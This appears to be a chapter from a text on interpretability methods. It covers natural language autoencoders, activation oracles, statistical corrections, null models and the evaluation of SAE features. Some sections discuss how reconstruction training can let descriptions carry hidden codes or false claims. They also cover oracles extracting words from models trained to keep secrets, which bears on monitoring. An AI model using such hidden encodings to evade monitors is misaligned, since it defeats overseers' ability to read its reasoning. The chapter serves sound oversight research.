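### Training a natural language autoencoder

A label describes a component's behavior across many texts, but an investigator often wants to know what a model represented at one moment. A list of the active SAE features and their labels gives part of the answer. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce ordinary sentences instead.

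An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the network under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt with one special token, and the activation vector replaces that token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages about the vector. The reconstructor is a copy of the network cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only those passages and produces a vector, which a learned linear transformation then adjusts.

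Write $h$ for the original activation, $V$ for the verbaliser, $R$ for the reconstructor and $t$ for the text. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The usual way of reporting the result is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2\right]},$$

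where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Some papers instead report the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which looks much higher. NLAs scale all activations to length 1, and for two vectors of that length the squared error is $2-2\cos$. If the variance is 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 means a squared error of 0.15 and a cosine of about 0.93. But always predicting the mean activation would already give a typical cosine of about 0.71.

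Training starts with a supervised stage called the warm start. Without it, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

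However, the prompt influenced the summaries by asking Claude which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what it must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating Claude's guesses about how another model processes text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

In the main stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce the kind that help the reconstructor recover the activation most accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

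The method takes a lot of compute. The main training stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### What reconstruction does not reward

$\mathcal{L}$ does not require the text to be true, or even readable. For example, a verbaliser could write "French" whenever the activation comes from German text and "German" whenever it comes from French text. A reconstructor trained with it would learn the swap and lose no accuracy, but a human reader would get the language wrong every time. Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score unchanged.

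Šekrst and Geld describe the problem as one of identifying without explaining. A description can pick out an activation without being accurate, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. On their reading, the warm start and the penalty keep the text in fluent English but don't make it true. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while FVE continued to rise.

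False details can also persist without being part of any code. If the reconstructor ignores the name of a king, the verbaliser can give a false one without increasing the reconstruction error. Useful details may also fail to reduce that error. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the other two still average to zero. The reconstructor has to output a single vector of length 1, so its expected squared error is 2 with or without the description.

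Lek and colleagues therefore replace the reconstructor with one that receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now helps because it rules out vertical activations that the noisy copy leaves possible. On three open models, this version kept most of the gain in useful information, and false claims increased less during training. But the reward still comes from predicting activations, so training can reward a false claim that improves the prediction.

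A higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more useful description either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several tests while training NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B. Results on all the tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method for a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written. They suggest that details that help reconstruction may displace details useful to a reader.

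### Looking for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE much more, but those edits also remove information, so the larger drops are only weak evidence of hidden codes.

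The paraphrase test can find a code that depends on exact wording, but it would miss the swap of French and German, because a paraphrase or French translation of "this text is in German" still means that the text is in German.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes of that kind in small networks trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation is known. He changed one claim at a time in the verbaliser's output and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor depended on some false claims. With a second reconstructor, trained without seeing that verbaliser's output, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims still mattered. This result showed that the first reconstructor had relied on private conventions.

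For full-sized models the evidence is mixed. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on the NLAs that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better when the test used their exact wording, which suggests that it and the model that wrote the descriptions had developed some conventions of their own.

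### False claims

A description often contains claims about the input text, for example that it mentions a certain person, and these are easy to check. Lek and colleagues split descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic into single claims and had a judge model compare each claim with the text up to the token in question. They also gave a judge only the description and had it answer questions about the text and pick the real continuation from ten candidates.

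| NLA for | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions contain a lot of information about the text, but most of their individual claims are wrong. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader would learn from the description that the passage was about a person's real name, but not what the name was.

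The error rates in the last column are probably somewhat too high, because a correct claim about what the model predicts will come next counts as unsupported if the earlier text doesn't imply it.

Two studies found no decline in the rate of false claims with training, even though deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose along with FVE. The studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical.

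Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's claims about the theme of a text were more often right than its claims about names or quotations. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentions, though the chronicle does belong to the right dynasty. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated points. Deleting a claim and measuring the effect on the reconstruction gives results that are too noisy to verify single claims.

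Dingeto's audit of the Qwen2.5-7B NLA gives one reason why themes do better. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test misses a lot, since in a control where a topic was known to be present, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing a description hardly affected the reconstruction, while masking the description's content words ruined the reconstruction. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general subject. It seems that many of the details were never in the activations and that the verbaliser filled them in.

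Denamganaï tested whether readers can use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a nearly true one. For about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote short accurate accounts and then up to eight rivals to each, with one or two claims changed. A judge had to pick the accurate one. Some rivals are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï measured how often the judge succeeded with evidence from the wrong conversation, and calculated

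$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{wrong evidence}}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{wrong evidence}}}.$$

A judge that read the NLA's description gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, readers of Qwen's descriptions gained 58% to 74%. This pattern fits the training objective, which never compares a description with a slightly different, false one.

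Rewarding accuracy directly helps. For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague claim is rarely false.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles by fine-tuning a copy of the network on questions with known answers. An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?". After the second layer, the procedure adds the activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

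$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The training data covered three tasks. The first was to answer questions about hidden instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. The second was to answer yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. The third was to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which needs no human labels. The full set had about a million examples, and training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100.

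Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each model gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was in neither the prompt nor the model's answers, so the oracle must have got it from the activations.

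The oracles were also often wrong and rarely expressed uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the score by about ten percentage points. They consider an oracle's mistakes harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would be. If an investigator asks whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian. However, an NLA may never mention what the investigator wants to know.

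In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame some of the invented and vague answers on the training questions, many of which may have no answer in the activation. They had Claude split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. Replacing the old questions about hidden instructions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Further changes, such as reading five layers at once, raised it to 0.44.

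They also filtered the oracle's answers by agreement. On a secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. For yes-or-no questions, they advise using the AUC of the oracle's preference for "yes" over "no", because some oracles answer "no" to almost everything. One such oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

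### Comparing with the input text

Most tests of these methods use questions that can be answered from the input text alone. The language model writing the description could pass them by reconstructing the text from the activation and reasoning about it, in which case the investigator could learn the same things by reading the text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods of putting activations into words with a baseline in which the same model reads the original text and the question. The first method is untrained and inserts an activation into a copy of the model, then asks the copy about it. The second is trained on questions about activations. The comparison uses six sets of factual questions from earlier papers, such as naming a country's currency.

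| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reads activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Trained, reads activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Reads only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most of the six sets, answering the questions from this imperfect copy was about as accurate as using the trained method. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method extracts anything from the activations beyond the input text.

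To test whether a reading model's answers reflect the target model's knowledge or its own, researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and taught these facts only to the target model. When the facts matched what a name would suggest, the trained method named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people, and to 0% with made-up names and attributes. They then taught the made-up facts only to the reading model. A method that reported only what the target model had learned should have scored zero, but the trained method got between 12% and 45% right. Some of the correct answers may be guesses from a short list of possible answers, but the reading model can only have got that list from its own training.

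Activation oracles do somewhat better on a similar test. On shuffled facts, oracles for open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. A low score is hard to interpret because the open models themselves answered most direct questions about these people correctly but were near chance on reworded yes-or-no questions. The facts may not have been stored in a form that any method could read reliably.

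Bazzani and Mossing found that a description can help even when the text contains the answer. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, wording each question 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The model seems to infer these attributes while predicting text without being able to report them when asked.

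This is consistent with Denamganaï's proof that an activation can hold no more information than the text does about facts the text settles. The proof concerns the information available, and Qwen3-8B is far from extracting all of it. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the documents alone. For facts of this kind, giving the text to a stronger model may be the simpler solution.

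Descriptions would be most valuable for questions the text doesn't settle, such as why a model behaved as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a test from unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the experimenters renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features.

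None of the three tools improved the predictor's accuracy for either of the models studied, and the same was true with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools changed some answers, but misled the predictor about as often as they helped. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

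Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little about what would have happened under a different prompt. Denamganaï's results suggest that, for at least one such question, the activation contains the information but the verbaliser leaves it out. He gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then repeated the questions without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge reading them recovered little of what the probe had found.

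## Ruling out chance and artefacts

Every method described so far involves a search. Network Dissection compares a neuron with 1,197 properties, and an agent may try dozens of labels, but readers usually see only the best match. If a researcher tests 1,000 properties unrelated to a component and accepts any match that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50 of them will pass.

If a component is compared with 1,000 unrelated properties, the strongest chance correlation can look convincing. It is typically about 0.33 with 100 test inputs and about 0.03 with 10,000. These figures assume roughly bell-shaped data, and chance matches can be stronger for components that are rarely active. If a component is active on only one of 100 inputs, and each of the 1,000 properties is also present on only one, about ten properties will match the component perfectly by chance.

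### A dead salmon and a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found that some significantly predicted emotional scenes.

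The paper reports a similar demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied, and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had not been trained. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

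The scattered correlations are mostly luck and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction. The probe's success probably has another cause. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Ruling out this explanation requires a comparison with a random network.

### Correcting for the number of tests

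A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a match at least as strong as the observed one. The simplest correction for testing many properties, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 properties, each match then needs a p-value below 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false match to at most 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

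$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05,$$

and accepts the first $k$ matches. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted matches will be false on average. When 40 out of 1,000 properties pass, the cut-off is 0.002, which is 40 times as lenient as Bonferroni's.

A correction for multiple testing has to count every test the researcher ran. Testing 1,000 properties on each of 4,000 neurons makes 4 million tests, and about 200,000 of them would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance.

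A label can pass a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons and still be a poor description of the component. On 100,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.015 would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 properties, though it explains only about 0.02% of the variance.

### Null models

A null model is a comparison system in which the claimed finding should not appear. Neural networks are unusually convenient in this respect, because researchers can build as many null models as they like. Different nulls rule out different explanations for a match:

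| Null model | What beating it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled property labels | The match is luck, or the method can fit anything |
| Random weights everywhere | The inputs and the architecture produce the match without training |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | The property was already readable from the word vectors |
| One layer with new random weights | The match does not depend on what that layer learned |
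| Randomly rotated activations | Arbitrary directions match properties as well as neurons do |
| Partly trained network | Early training was enough |

Control tasks for probes follow the same logic by giving words random labels. Bau and colleagues used rotation as the null in their AlexNet experiment. Rotation suits claims about individual neurons but is useless for the linear probes described earlier, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same predictions.

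*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test. Apply the method to the real network and record its score $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then draw $B$ null models, apply the same method to each, and record the scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

For example, if three of 100 null models score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level for any number of null models $B$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.0099 for 100 null models and 0.048 for 20, so 20 are just enough for a single test at the 5% level.

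These null models are far too few for 1,000 separate tests with Bonferroni's correction, which would need 19,999. Repeating the whole search on each null model takes less computation. Let $T_b$ be the best label's score on null model $b$. The test then compares the best score from the original search with the best scores from the null models, so it already allows for the size of the search.

### Probes against random networks

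The same paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each time.

In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained network comfortably beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. The advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

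The second task was to predict parts of speech. Only the middle layers did better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than over the baseline of always choosing the most common answer. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers, so comparing trained and random networks measures what the trained layers add. Layers that did no better than the random networks may therefore still contain the information.

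The third was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. The null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved it. In the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models. This is strong evidence that training the layers above the word vectors added something, even though most of the probe's success came from the word vectors.

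### SAE features of random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. Some versions had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained word vectors. Another was the model before training. A control kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

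For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. Trained and randomised networks had similar curves, and the control was close to chance. The table averages the published scores of ten randomly sampled features per version, two from each of layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 of the largest model.

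| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | 0.83 | 0.62–0.97 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.46–0.57 |

Ten features are too few to establish the size of the trained network's lead. But a reader who saw only a score of 0.9 could not tell which of the first two networks it came from.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that trained and randomised networks differed. At every depth of the randomised networks, many features were active on a single token, such as "record". In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, and some features that covered many different tokens still had accurate labels. Random layers preserve enough of a word's identity for an SAE to find it, and a label that names one word easily scores well. The control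 had no single-token features because its words had no consistent vectors.

The scoring was also lenient. In one randomised network, a feature was active on the ends of words such as "haunted" and "undaunted", yet a label describing it as responding to the token "ol" scored 0.926.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks beyond what random ones contain. Other methods can separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features directly in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and randomly initialised copies scored 0.60 to 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.75, the search found none of the 175 features in two of the random models and 11 in the third, Mistral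 7B. The comparison used one random copy per model, so the Monte Carlo test could not give any single model a p-value below 0.5, but the gap is large and appears in all three.

A different null model randomises the SAE and leaves the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started each SAE direction at a random vector and let training move it only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the start. On Gemma 2 2B, labels for these features had an accuracy of 0.88 on a balanced set of active and inactive passages, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

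That null is weaker than it sounds because it still allows some learning. When a direction has a cosine of 0.8 to its random start, 36% of its squared length can still come from training, and the SAE's encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was also trained. Stricter versions did worse on some measures. With completely fixed directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance in activations instead of 85%. With a random encoder instead, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

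Probing was less able to distinguish learned directions from fixed random ones. A probe that used only the best single feature for each property reached an accuracy of 0.70 with either. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features searched, since an SAE with 73,728 features will contain some that track a property by chance. They present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and suggest that a new design should have to beat these baselines by a clear margin.

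### A guarantee for the winning label

Null models test whether a match could arise without the claimed cause. A separate problem is how far the measured score could be from the true one. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with a standard result from learning theory. The same mathematics applies because labelling a neuron is the reverse of training a network, with the search being for a human label that fits a function rather than a function that fits human labels.

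Let $C$ be a finite list of candidate properties. For each property $p$, let $s(p)$ be its true match score over the whole population of inputs and $\hat s(p)$ its measured score on a random sample. Let $r(\delta)$ be a margin of error that the measured score of a single property exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. Then

$$\Pr\left[\,\max_{p\in C}\,\lvert \hat s(p)-s(p)\rvert \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

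With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's measured score is within the margin of its true score, including the winner's. Each candidate's score falls outside the margin with probability at most $\delta/|C|$, so the probability that any of them does is at most $|C|\times\delta/|C| = \delta$, which is Bonferroni's correction again. In that case, the winner's true score is at most two margins below that of the best candidate.

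For accuracy on $n$ inputs, the margin is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For IoU, recall and precision, $n$ counts only the inputs in the score's denominator. The table gives the margins for the label "contracts" in the earlier example of 100,000 passages, with 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence.

| Score | Measured value | Inputs that count | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 100,000 | 0.007 |
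| IoU | 0.36 | 2,200 | 0.049 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 2,000 | 0.051 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.073 |

Accuracy has the smallest margin, 0.007, and converged fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but these are poor reasons to use it. The margin is still too wide to separate "contracts" from a label that never applies, whose accuracy was only 0.004 higher. The IoU of "legal text" is 0.10, far enough below 0.36 that IoU's wider margin doesn't matter.

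The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With a million candidates instead of 1,000, the margin for accuracy grows from 0.007 to 0.009. The theorem could also cover a language model that can write any label of up to ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000, but the margin for an IoU on 2,200 inputs would then be about 0.15. Scoring the finished label on fresh inputs reduces the margin to 0.029, because there is then only one candidate. The sample size has a larger effect, and quadrupling it halves the margin.

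This guarantee of faithfulness, as Yan and colleagues call it, covers only the match score on inputs from the same population. It doesn't extend to new kinds of text or to what the network does with the component. It also assumes that the property labels are correct and that the inputs are independent, although tokens from the same passage tend to resemble each other.

### Sets of labels

A small margin can still leave several labels in contention. Yan and colleagues therefore propose a bootstrap procedure, which works with any labelling method:

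1. Draw $K$ new datasets, each the same size as the original, by sampling from the original test inputs with replacement.
2. Run the labelling method on each and record the winning label.
3. Count how often each label wins, then add labels to a set, most frequent first, until together they account for a chosen share of the runs, such as 95 out of 100.

If "dog" won 70 runs, "pet" 27 and "fur" 3, the set would be "dog" and "pet". The procedure takes little extra computation because it computes the activations only once. In one test, 100 runs added about 30% to the running time.

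They tried it on ResNet-50 with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels using a model that compares images with phrases. The table also includes two other image classifiers.

| Network | Method | Share of runs won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
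| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

A single published label doesn't show how much the choice of label varies between runs. On ResNet-50, even the steadier of the two methods chose a different label in about a fifth of the runs on average, and neither method was steadier on all three networks.

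Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other candidate's by some margin $\Delta$. If the right label is missing from the list, the procedure may return the same wrong label every time. For example, Bau and colleagues' method labelled a neuron for horizontal lines "crosswalk", and that label could easily pass this test of stability.

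The second assumption fails for near-synonyms. Suppose 2,200 inputs count towards the IoU of each of 1,000 candidates. The theorem limits the chance of choosing a wrong label to about 3% if the right one leads by 0.10, but if it leads by only 0.05, the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The bound also assumes that the $K$ runs are independent, although they all resample the same inputs and so share any bias in those inputs. The sets are useful for showing instability, but their stated coverage is less reliable.

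### Four ways for a label to fail

Chance is only one of the reasons why a label can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures, which call for different remedies:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected tests | "Dog" wins on one sample and "pet" on another | More inputs, corrections, error bars |
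| Misspecification: even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | A one-phrase label for a neuron that responds to snow and dogs | Allowing richer labels |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two properties that always occur together | New kinds of input, interventions, fewer allowed explanations |
| A claim that outruns the measurement | "The network computes sentiment", because a probe can read it | Null models, or a narrower claim |

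The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a claim that goes beyond what was measured. Much of the work on SAE evaluation has focused on better scores, which can reveal misspecification but do not address non-identifiability.

### Why more data may not help

Yan and colleagues mention a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. Suppose every scan with lung opacity in one hospital's archive has a certain corner mark and no other scan does. "Lung opacity" and "corner mark" then have the same value on every image, so they get the same match score. The margin of error might be 0.2 with 100 scans and tiny with a million, but the two labels would still have equal scores.

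A scan from a second hospital, or an edited image with the mark removed, could distinguish between the two labels. Both are new kinds of question, which more images from the original archive could not answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves more generally that, when at least one allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding kinds of question can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Until a test distinguishes between the two labels, a researcher should report both.

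Interventions don't automatically solve the problem, since a network with redundant causal pathways can support several causal stories at once.

SAEs have a related difficulty, because different sets of directions can reconstruct activations about equally well. In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features. Another type recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies varied as widely as they do in practice.

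The usual check on real networks is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, identical except for the seed, and counted how often each feature had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

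The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features did. The unstable features also had more superficial labels, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

The unstable features from different runs still occupied much the same region of activation space, which each SAE had divided up differently, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where SAEs found the right region but not the individual features used to generate the data. A claim about the region may therefore be reliable even when a label for one of its directions is not. Retraining with a few seeds and marking the features that reappear is a worthwhile check when labelling SAE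 features, though it takes a lot of compute for large models.

### Objections to the statistical view

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers five alternative views, including the realist one discussed earlier, on which a network implements one true algorithm.

The paper argues that many of the field's improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to researchers who would say that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The response is fair for the failures in this section, but better methods still matter for misspecification, which no test can fix.

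Simplicity can help interpretability researchers choose between equally good explanations, as it is said to do for scientists, but it doesn't always leave only one. The paper partly accepts this approach, because preferring simple explanations restricts which ones are allowed. However, "lung opacity" and "corner mark" are equally short labels, and even if one were shorter, that wouldn't show which property the neuron responds to.

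A third group would treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without causal claims. This is compatible with the paper's approach as long as the claims are descriptive, but many interpretability claims are causal.

Pragmatists would judge an explanation by whether it helps with a concrete task. The paper shares this aim but points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if it lacks a null model. If labels from a random network helped users as much as labels from the trained one, the benefit would not come from anything learned in training.

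The paper exempts both exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for later testing, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. It also says its framework doesn't apply without a fixed distribution of inputs.

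## Testing whether the component does what the summary says

A component can match a property too closely for luck to explain and still have no effect on what the network does. Let $p$ be whether a text is in French, $a$ the activation of some component, and $y$ whether the network replies in French. In one network, $a = p$ and $y = p$, because the reply depends on the text's language through a route that bypasses the component. In another, $a = p$ and $y = a$, so the component controls the reply.

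| Text | $a$ | $y$, either network | $y$ after setting $a$ to 0, component bypassed | $y$ after setting $a$ to 0, component in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, the component has a correlation of 1 with the property and with the output, so no amount of extra text would distinguish the networks. Changing $a$ does distinguish them, because only one network uses the component to choose its reply, even though the property can be decoded from the component in both.

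### Ablation and amnesic probing

The weakest test of a causal role is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's normal activation and check whether the network's behaviour changes. They may set the activation to zero or to its average, add noise to it, or replace it with its value on another, randomly chosen input.

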